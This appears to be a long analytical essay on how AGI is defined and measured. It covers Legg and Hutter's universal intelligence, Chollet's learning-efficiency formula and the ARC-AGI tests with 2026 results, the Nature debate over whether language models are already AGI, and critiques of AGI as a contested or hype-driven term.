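Shane Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter had already tried to put general ability into a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything it acts in, such as a game, that sends back observations and a numerical reward. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn from what happens. Its score is

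Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which means a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
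- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

A specialist does badly on this measure. Deep Blue would collect a lot of reward at chess, but chess is a single complex environment with a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter conclude that a crude program that only records which action brought reward after each observation would outscore Deep Blue, because it would collect a little reward in almost every environment.

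Nobody can compute Υ, because nobody can compute K. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, we would have to run every shorter program and see what it produces. Some of those programs never stop, and no method can always distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. There are also infinitely many environments to test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe Υ as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close it has come. A practical test would have to run the agent in a sample of randomly generated environments.

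Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be good even if we can only test imperfectly whether something meets it. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence has none. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help an official who has to check a company's claim.

The weights are also open to dispute. The length of a program depends on the language we write it in, so the choice of language can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for very capable agents, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. The preference for simple environments rests on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the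 breadth of the measure but rejects this reason for the weights.

### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter concede that people might not score very highly on their measure, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. Chollet takes this specialisation as a reason to abandon the idea of universal intelligence. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule. Chollet would therefore compare machines with people only on the kinds of task that people can learn.

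Within that range, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Each task contributes roughly

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Priors are the part of the solution that is in the system before it starts learning the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, so repetition of what it already knows doesn't count. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the final solution that the system can't get from its starting knowledge and the simplest solution to the practice examples. It is zero if that simplest solution also works in the test. The full formula weights each task by its value and averages over all tasks in the chosen range.

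Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.3 for both. The first starts with a tenth of the solution and gets another two tenths from practice, so its efficiency is 0.3 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 1. The second starts with half the solution and gets the other half from practice, so its efficiency is 0.3. They would get the same score on a benchmark, but by Chollet's formula the first is more than three times as intelligent.

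Legg and Hutter would not penalise the second system for its built-in knowledge. They give credit for fast learning, because a slow learner misses rewards, but they think it is a mistake to judge intelligence relative to the resources behind it. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. The example is about computing power, which Chollet's formula also leaves out, but it raises the same doubt about dividing an ability by the resources it required.

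Chollet's formula can't be computed exactly either, since it also relies on the lengths of shortest programs. Chollet offers it as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the idea, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, which seems about right.

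### How the ARC-AGI tests work

Along with the definition, Chollet proposed a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and must produce the second one exactly. Every task has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help. The tasks require only what psychologists think people know from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist, how to count small numbers and what is inside or outside a shape.

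ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on an average task from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Chollet had admitted in 2019 that the first test gave people and machines little chance to try out ideas and learn from the results, and the games removed this limitation.

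The scoring also changed, from counting correct answers in the first two versions to measuring how many actions a system needs in ARC-AGI-3. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI took, the level score is (*h* ÷ *a*)², with a cap for systems that beat the baseline. With a baseline of 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A system that won every level with twice the human number of actions would therefore score 25%, even though its success rate was 100%.

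ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten people finished each one. The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed a level, so it excludes people who got stuck. A typical person would probably score well below 100%.

### How quickly AI caught up

The scores for 2026 in this table, apart from the one at ARC-AGI-3's release, come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

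| Test | Released | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 competition winner) | 53.5% (2024 competition); 98.5% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 competition winner) | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026); 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at release) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6, July 2026); 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 99.95% (GPT-6, September 2026); 100% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |

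The competition winners and the commercial models worked under different conditions, so they can be compared only roughly. ARC Prize reported, for example, that the 2025 winner used a small model at a cost of $0.20 per task. Even so, progress clearly sped up. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years, until OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason step by step before answering, while ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for little more than a year.

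An AI model achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 just over five months after the benchmark's release. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software around a model during a test, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, so some of the improvement came from the harness. The lower score was still about eight times GPT-5.6's score two months earlier. Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

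Some models still do well on the older tests and fail the newest. Meta's Muse Spark Open, tested in October 2026, scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3. The low score means that the model failed the great majority of the levels, rather than completing them inefficiently. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes should earn at least about 4%. An official who relied on ARC-AGI-1 alone would have greatly overestimated how well this model handles unfamiliar situations.

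### Tests of novelty become training targets

The official test tasks for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were secret, but they resembled the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could take advantage of this. A model invents new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such puzzles, the secret tasks are no longer very new to the model.

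ARC Prize believes this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its main evidence is a reasoning record from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles represent each colour by a number, and the model used the correct colour names although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor which number stood for which colour. This strongly suggests that Gemini had seen ARC data in training, but doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

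For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made only 25 games public and kept 110 private, deliberately making the private ones different. It also found how much human help could distort a score. Outside researchers built harnesses with a few public games in mind, and ARC Prize then tested them on other games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers' strategies happened to suit the first game but didn't help in the second, so the 97.1% partly measured the researchers' contribution.

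These precautions slow the problem but don't remove it. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the games to the developer's servers, which creates a small risk of a leak. It therefore reserves half of the private games for its competition. Developers can also make games that resemble the public ones and train on those. A government that wanted to judge AGI by learning ability would have to keep commissioning new tests and trust old results less each year.

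### ARC Prize's warning about its own test

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not call the model AGI. The foundation had said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

This doesn't fit well with some of ARC Prize's other statements. It has written that we can declare AGI when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* presented its data on people as the "receipt" for the claim that AGI had not arrived. By September, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

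A critic could call this the AI effect. The foundation has a reasonable defence, since it announced the limit before any model came near it, and a system that matches people at one kind of game may not match them at everything else. The lack of any sufficient result is harder to defend. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "a moving target", so a low score can count against a system but no score can establish that it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a related worry that the earlier grid puzzles may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

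A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a system is efficient in Chollet's sense. His formula divides by priors and experience, while the test counts only the actions a system takes in the game. It leaves out the vast amount of text a model trained on and the computing power it uses to think between moves. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar accuracy on ARC tests can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

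Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had shown that a good score on the first test predicted success at anything else. He suggested that a machine with human-level scores could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative and warned that a machine might pass the test through unintelligent shortcuts. Muse Spark Open's failure at ARC-AGI-3 suggests that his caution was justified.

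### Is fake AGI about the source of success?

If AGI is the ability to learn new tasks, people in power could be wrong to accept a system as AGI even if it succeeded at nearly everything they tried. Fake AGI would then be a system whose success came from preparation rather than from learning, however often it succeeded.

Suppose a system prepares 98 of 100 tax returns correctly after training on millions of old ones. Parliament then rewrites the tax code. Accountants read the new rules and still get 95 right, but the system gets only 55. Asking how the system achieved its 98% might have revealed this risk, which the figure alone did not. So how a system achieves a success rate is important evidence about whether the rate will last.

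This doesn't mean that the source should replace the rate in the definition. The 55% rate harmed the tax office. If the system had still got 98 right under the new rules, the office would have had little reason to care how. A system that could learn any office job from three examples, but then got 40 tasks in 100 wrong, would also be a poor replacement for the staff, however impressive its learning. Chollet's own approach allows for this, because it compares how efficiently systems learn only once they have reached the same level of skill.

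The two criteria completely disagree only in an imaginary case. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that a machine could seem intelligent without having any intelligence, perhaps by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter would give such a machine the same score as a real learner with the same behaviour, since they don't care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside". Under Chollet's formula, the machine would score lower because its answers are built in. But the table would be far too large to build, so a real system that kept succeeding at truly new tasks would almost certainly be learning.

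Evaluators could therefore use Chollet's insight more simply, by reporting success rates on familiar and new tasks separately. The tax system would have a high rate on familiar tasks and a moderate rate on new ones. If officials had accepted it as AGI because of its success on familiar tasks, it would be fake AGI under the original definition, as long as that definition counts new tasks.

The second figure matters little to many buyers. Chollet agrees that task performance is the right measure when all we want is the task done. A firm whose invoices hardly change from year to year needs a system that sorts invoices, and it doesn't matter if the system took a million examples to learn what a clerk learns in a morning. Inefficient training can also be good value, because a developer can train a model once and sell it to thousands of firms, while each clerk has to learn the job separately.

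Learning efficiency matters more when examples are scarce or answers are hard to check. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in April 2026 that reasoning models could automate work only in fields that their training covered well and where answers could be checked exactly. Companies can pay to create those conditions where they expect a profit, as they did for programming. A health ministry in the first week of an unknown epidemic has no past cases to train a model on, and it may not find out for months whether the model's advice was right.

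## The view that broad but fallible systems are already AGI

Some researchers think that AGI already exists, and that people who deny it hold machines to a higher standard than humans. People forget things, misjudge risks and fail exams, and nobody is good at everything, yet we regard nearly every adult as generally intelligent. These researchers argue that frequent failure alone should therefore not disqualify a broad system. A ministry that accepted such a system as AGI might then be right, in which case the system would not be fake AGI.

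In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard were already AGI, while granting that they invented citations and got simple arithmetic wrong. They compared the chatbots with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for many different jobs. Similarly, a chatbot could discuss almost any topic, work in dozens of languages and attempt tasks its designers had never thought of.

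The comparison does not extend to reliability, because ENIAC, apart from faults, correctly carried out whatever program people gave it, whereas a chatbot will attempt almost any task but may do it badly. Morris and colleagues, who also worked for Google, ranked the same generation of chatbots as only "Emerging AGI". The two groups largely agreed about what the chatbots could do but disagreed about whether that was enough to count as AGI.

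### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, the journal Nature published a commentary called *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They answered yes. From the account that Johnson wrote for the University of California and the passages that critics quote, we can reconstruct the argument as follows:

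1. General intelligence is the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It requires breadth, which means ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, which means strong performance within them.
2. Individual people have general intelligence.
3. So general intelligence can't require anything that individual people lack.
4. We infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
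5. Large language models now do at least as well as people whom we credit with general intelligence.
6. So large language models have general intelligence too.

Chen and colleagues use the third step to reject several requirements. A general intelligence need not be perfect, since even specialists have gaps in their knowledge. It need not master every kind of task, since no person does. It need not work like a human brain, which is only one possible design, and it need not be a superintelligence that exceeds people at everything. Chen writes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

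Some people would reject the second step. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that Chen and colleagues mention the view that even people lack general intelligence, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. *Turing cycles* (2026) comes close to that view by describing human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", which makes the answer to the commentary's question partly yes and partly no.

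In the fifth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test checks. The middle tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields and competent creative work. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They judge that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the lower two tiers, and argue that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

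Success at the expert tier is strong evidence of a system's depth, but evaluators have to check breadth separately. If a student wins a mathematics olympiad, we can safely assume that she can also label a drawing of an animal, because human abilities tend to come together, but we can't assume this about a machine. In February 2026, a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* described models that drew a possum well but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's term for systems with such uneven abilities, "savant" AI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had themselves warned that passing a law exam does not qualify a model to be a lawyer.

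### Answers to the usual objections

Chen and colleagues answer most objections with a person, or an imagined being, that has the supposed defect but still seems intelligent.

| Objection to calling language models AGI | Reply by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| They have no model of the physical world | Having one only requires the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different |
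| They know only words | Language is a very powerful way of recording knowledge about reality |
| They have no body | The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and we would call an alien who spoke to us by radio intelligent |
| They have no goals of their own | An oracle that answered accurately, but only when someone asked, would still be intelligent |
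| They state falsehoods confidently | People have false memories and also assert them confidently |
| They need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year |

The reply about chess masters works only if intelligence means skill. The two masters are equally good at chess, but we would expect the faster learner to do better at an unfamiliar game. Chollet and others who define intelligence as efficient learning would say they want to measure this difference.

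Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, criticizes the reply about the body. He notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that people can do, yet call it anthropocentric bias to require tasks that people do with their bodies. An alien that communicates by radio might be very intelligent without meeting that definition. Chen and colleagues could restrict the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, but they would then have to defend the restriction rather than accuse their critics of bias.

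Confident falsehoods matter most for fake AGI because they directly affect how often a system succeeds. People make mistakes, so some errors must be compatible with general intelligence, but it doesn't follow that any number of errors is, or that all errors are equally harmful. One commenter on Daily Nous says that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly what the limits of her knowledge are, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable.

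To defend a fallible system by comparing it with people, we need to know how often each is wrong and how well each recognizes its own errors. Suppose two advisers each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The first marks 25 answers as doubtful, including 18 of the 20 errors, so a client who checks only those 25 is left with two errors. The second is equally confident about every answer, so the client would typically have to check about 90 to find as many errors. This makes the first adviser much more useful, despite their equal success rates.

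The examples are also weak because each removes one ability and leaves the others in place. Hawking could barely move, but he chose his own research problems and remembered last week's work. A person with severe amnesia keeps few new memories but can still see, move and decide what to do. Even if general intelligence doesn't require any single one of these abilities, a system that lacked all of them might not have it.

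A commenter on Leiter Reports objects that comparing a model with individual people sets the bar too low. Chen and colleagues don't require a model to match both the best number theorist and the best physicist, because no person masters both fields. The commenter replies that a model has vast amounts of data, memory and energy, and that a person with the same resources would do at least as well. This is a good reason to be less impressed by the model, but not to deny that it can do the tasks. A buyer who wants them done will care about the cost rather than whether the comparison is fair.

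### Is behaving intelligently enough?

The fourth step of the argument, that we should judge machines by their behaviour, relies on functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that functionalism was a more reasonable guide before companies began to build machines to satisfy it. Engineers now optimise language models to produce the outward signs of thought. If we then take those signs as evidence of thought, our reasoning is circular, because we are evaluating the system by the standard it was built to meet.

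The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point with an analogy. In a grocery shop, a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had been making imitation fruit, a quick look would no longer be enough. He concludes that demanding more evidence from a machine than from a person isn't bias, because we know engineers built the machine to produce humanlike output.

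Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, adds that we have no explanation other than intelligence for intelligent behaviour in people, but we know that a language model works by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks that this explains the model's behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. The explanation seems too general, because it doesn't tell us why a model solves one equation and fails another, just as saying that neurons fire doesn't tell us why a student does. Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, says that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

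In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also argues that it is too broad to distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would let a miner call his pyrite gold. For Feser, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, whereas a computer only manipulates symbols whose meaning people supply.

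Salvaggio's charge of circularity is strong against tests in which a judge decides whether a text sounds human, because training on human writing makes a model sound more human whether or not what it writes is true. The charge is much weaker where someone can check the result. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can program is hard to distinguish from one that can. He thinks the difference matters more for work such as consoling a lonely person, where producing the right words may not be the same as doing the job.

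These objections can't show that a particular system is fake AGI, because fake AGI depends on success rates. If a model did every job as well as a skilled adult, Feser would still deny that it was intelligent, but an employer would not have overestimated what it could do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish criticism of how a system works from criticism of what it can achieve, and only the second kind could show that a system is fake AGI.

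### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

A stronger reply for this purpose concerns performance. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which expands their short response in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues mistake high benchmark scores for the flexible competence that "AGI" originally meant. A model trained on questions like those in a benchmark may do well on the test but fail in practice, where conditions differ slightly.

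In medical studies, models kept answering correctly when key information was missing, which suggests that they had found shortcuts, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests, although it could only handle a few common types of question. Its score was therefore very little evidence of the broader abilities that the same score would indicate in a person.

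Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models usually gave a confident answer even when told that the matter was uncertain. This is better evidence than a general argument about how models work, because it identifies a difference that would matter to a user. It also supports the worry that models, like the second adviser above, don't indicate which of their answers are doubtful.

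Their argument against judging by behaviour is less convincing. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, and say this didn't show abstract thought or flexible reasoning. That is true, but the example shows that one kind of test isn't enough. We would find out what the pigeons lacked by giving them harder and more varied tasks, which means observing more behaviour.

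The economic evidence is weak too. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms saw meaningful returns from AI. Low returns could mean that the systems are not very capable, or that firms have been slow to reorganise their work around them. The forecast, which dates from 2025, also predates the systems whose abilities are now in dispute.

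### Did anyone move the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing what "AGI" means. In an online debate at the end of 2025, one participant said that people in 2010 would have counted a machine as AGI if it could play chess and discuss the game, and that language models had met this standard around 2021. Another participant searched the older literature and found no such agreement. Most early definitions were too vague to test, and the clearest one required a machine to learn any job a person could do. The definitions and tests below all date from before 2015.

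| Date | Standard | How language models compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Play chess well, which Allen Newell and colleagues thought would reach the "core of human intellectual endeavor" | Deep Blue met this in 1997 without being general |
| 2005 | Be able to learn any of the thousands of jobs that people do (Nils Nilsson) | Not met, partly because many jobs are physical |
| 2007 | Solve varied problems, learn to solve new ones, and have some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" (Goertzel and Pennachin's book) | They solve varied problems, but how far they meet the other conditions is disputed |
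| 2012 | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house (Goertzel and colleagues) | A language model would need a robot |
| 2013 | Convince half the judges that it is human during a 30-minute conversation with sound and images (expected rules for the Loebner Prize) | GPT-4.5 convinced judges 73% of the time, but in five minutes of text |

People who say that machines have passed the old tests are right about chess and partly right about conversation. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that people still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test and about what passing would prove. But Nilsson's standard is far more demanding, and it predates the current debate. Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, wrote that human-level AI would mean that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the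 Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, adopted this as a practical goal for the field. They also wanted a system to learn continually and take on new tasks without reprogramming.

People in the field had already considered the argument from human fallibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) suggested turning Nilsson's standard into a long list of vocational exams, and admitted that this was "a bit 'unfair'" because probably no single person could pass them all. It kept the standard because many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to learn much faster. At least some people therefore deliberately set the bar above the level of any individual, and explained why, long before a language model came near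 it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues are wrong to treat economic definitions of AGI as a recent departure from an original emphasis on flexibility. Gubrud's 1997 definition was about machines that could replace people in industrial and military operations, and Nilsson's was about paid work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also criticise definitions based on behaviour, yet they cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an original definition. That measure depends entirely on behaviour, since it counts only the rewards an agent collects.

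Chen and colleagues also departed from earlier usage by saying that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. Goertzel and Pennachin's book had included "autonomous self-control" in its description of AGI. *Turing cycles* points out a related shift within the commentary, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second term has much stronger associations because people often use it almost interchangeably with "superintelligence". Someone who accepts that a chatbot has general intelligence in a modest sense may therefore end up agreeing to a much stronger claim.

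The best explanation for the changes is that earlier researchers, as with chess, reasonably but wrongly expected that a machine able to discuss philosophy and write software would also be able to do the easier things that people do. Models turned out to have very uneven abilities, so critics had good reason to ask for more.

### What each side has to show

People who say that AGI is here have to show that a system is competent across a representative range of tasks, including easy ones, and that its errors are no more frequent and no harder to catch than a person's. They also have to specify which person they are comparing it with. One participant in the online discussions proposed the median human after a month's training in each computer task. Most people couldn't meet that standard today, since few have trained in every task, but it doesn't require exceptional talent at any of them.

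Critics have to name a failure that matters for general competence and isn't shared by ordinary people, and should do so before the next model appears. Quattrociocchi and colleagues went some way towards this in early 2026, when they said that language models struggled with long tasks and unfamiliar situations, depended heavily on human help and lacked lasting goals of their own. They also discounted the models' solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because the models had mostly recombined known techniques and some of the problems were obscure rather than deep.

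Some of these criticisms are now out of date. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the obscurity of the problems no longer explains its success there. Leading models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is also hard to reconcile with the claim that language models in general can't cope with novelty. Muse Spark Open failed on the same games, however, so the claim still holds for some models.

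The criticism about human help has weakened less. Astra did much better on those games with a harness that preserved its reasoning, so the software people built around the model still made a large difference. Whether this counts against the model depends on whether a buyer also gets the better harness, since a company that buys the model alone may not have a system that can do the task.

Chen and colleagues claimed that general intelligence doesn't require lasting goals of one's own. They never claimed that models had such goals. No test result can settle whether general intelligence requires them, or whether Feser is right to object that computers don't grasp meaning.

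By late 2026, the claim that AGI exists was therefore stronger than when Chen and colleagues made it, if AGI means a system that can match the range of desk work one educated adult could do. People would still have to check such a system's work on easy tasks as carefully as on hard ones. The claim remains false by Nilsson's standard. An official who accepts the modest version of the claim but plans as though machines could learn any job makes the mistake that defines fake AGI, even if the researchers who advised the official were right.

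## The view that AGI is whatever powerful institutions accept as AGI

A court interpreting a contract that contains the term "AGI" and a ministry setting next year's budget can't wait for researchers to agree on a definition. Someone in authority decides, and other people act on the decision. One could conclude that a system is AGI if powerful enough institutions accept it as AGI, and that test results matter only when they influence those institutions.

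Taken literally, this view makes fake AGI impossible, because powerful institutions could never be wrong when they accept a system as AGI. The scholars whose work supports the view don't go that far. They study who gets to define AGI and who gains from the definition, and several want to limit that power. But anyone who calls a system fake AGI needs to explain why the literal version is wrong.

### Why an institution's verdict might settle the matter

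Some categories depend on acceptance. A banknote is money because people take it as payment, and a chemist could not tell whether it was money by analysing the paper. A defender of this view thinks "AGI" works the same way, because researchers have not agreed on a property to look for. DeepMind's levels compare a system's performance with people's, the score by Hendrycks and colleagues measures a profile of mental abilities, and Chollet's tests measure learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that these are three different quantities, not estimates of the same one. Better measurement can settle disputes about how a system scores on each, but not about which quantity matters most.

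Institutions often have to decide whether a system counts as AGI. If a law applies only to AGI, a regulator has to treat each system as covered or not covered. These decisions also have effects that a test score alone does not. If a licence ends when a company's board declares AGI, it ends on the day of the declaration, even if the system later does badly on a new benchmark. Investors and competitors then have to adjust to the declaration whether or not they believe it.

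Acceptance by powerful institutions explains the practical effects of the term "AGI" better than any test does. Whether their acceptance also makes the label correct depends partly on why definitions of AGI differ so much.

### Values inside the definitions

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes something and evaluates it. Calling an act "cruel", for example, describes the act and also condemns it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that "intelligence" is thick too, since calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it. Anyone who defines AGI must therefore decide which abilities are worth counting, and cannot settle that by experiment.

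Their most explicit example is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, a machine could be AGI even if it was very bad at the unpaid work of raising a child or caring for an elderly parent. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed an even more commercial test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months.

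Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also find value judgments in the DeepMind scale, although DeepMind meant it only to provide a common vocabulary. One is the decision to count things that people value for non-economic reasons. Another is to leave out physical tasks, which puzzles them because such tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones.

Psychologists had a similar dispute about human intelligence. In 1923 Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". This definition makes intelligence easy to measure, but it gives up the question of whether the tests measure the right thing. Critics have since raised that question repeatedly, for example by arguing that standard tests are unfair to disabled people. Someone who defines AGI as whatever powerful institutions accept likewise gives up the question of whether those institutions are right.

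The argument about values shows that people have to choose what to count, but not that the result is also a matter of choice. Parents may disagree about whether a school should aim for good exam results or happy pupils, but the number of pupils who passed is the same for all of them. Similarly, whether a machine outperforms people at most paid work is a factual question, even if someone asks it for a questionable reason.

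*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* expresses doubt that the disagreement would end if researchers knew more about what the systems can do. It draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who in 1956 described "essentially contested concepts", terms from politics, art and morality over which competent people disagree endlessly because the terms combine description with approval. "AGI" shares several of their features. It expresses approval, it has many parts that people can weigh differently, and the rival parties know that others use it differently.

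One of Gallie's conditions is that the parties recognise a common example of the concept, and it is unclear whether "AGI" meets this condition. An adult human is the obvious candidate, but no individual person meets Aguirre's definition of "full AGI". Still, the history of the term fits Gallie's prediction. When Microsoft researchers said in 2023 that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done and disputed only whether it counted as general intelligence.

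The prediction probably has a limit, because a machine that did every job better than the best human specialist and learned new ones faster would be AGI under the performance-based, economic and learning-based definitions alike. People disagree most about whether a system is AGI when it is broad but succeeds only some of the time, as fake AGI does.

### Who gains from a vague term?

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term's vagueness is useful to the people who use it. They say definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them, and the promise of AGI helps technology executives avoid accountability while they raise money. They cite the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who said there was no need to worry about the emissions of AI systems because AGI would solve climate change. Nobody can check that claim until someone specifies what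 AGI is. Hanna and Bender also think promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate, a huge American investment in computing, and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives had passed.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains how such promises can survive for so long. Ordinary hype surrounds a particular product and fades if the product disappoints, whereas "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at an undefined future time, which makes the promise "nearly impossible to verify in the present". The unclear date also helps the promise survive, because investors hear that AGI is close enough to need their money now, while critics who ask for results hear that it may take decades. Belsunces Gonçalves accepts that the lack of a definition may damage research, but thinks it benefits investors and companies because it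 rules out so few outcomes.

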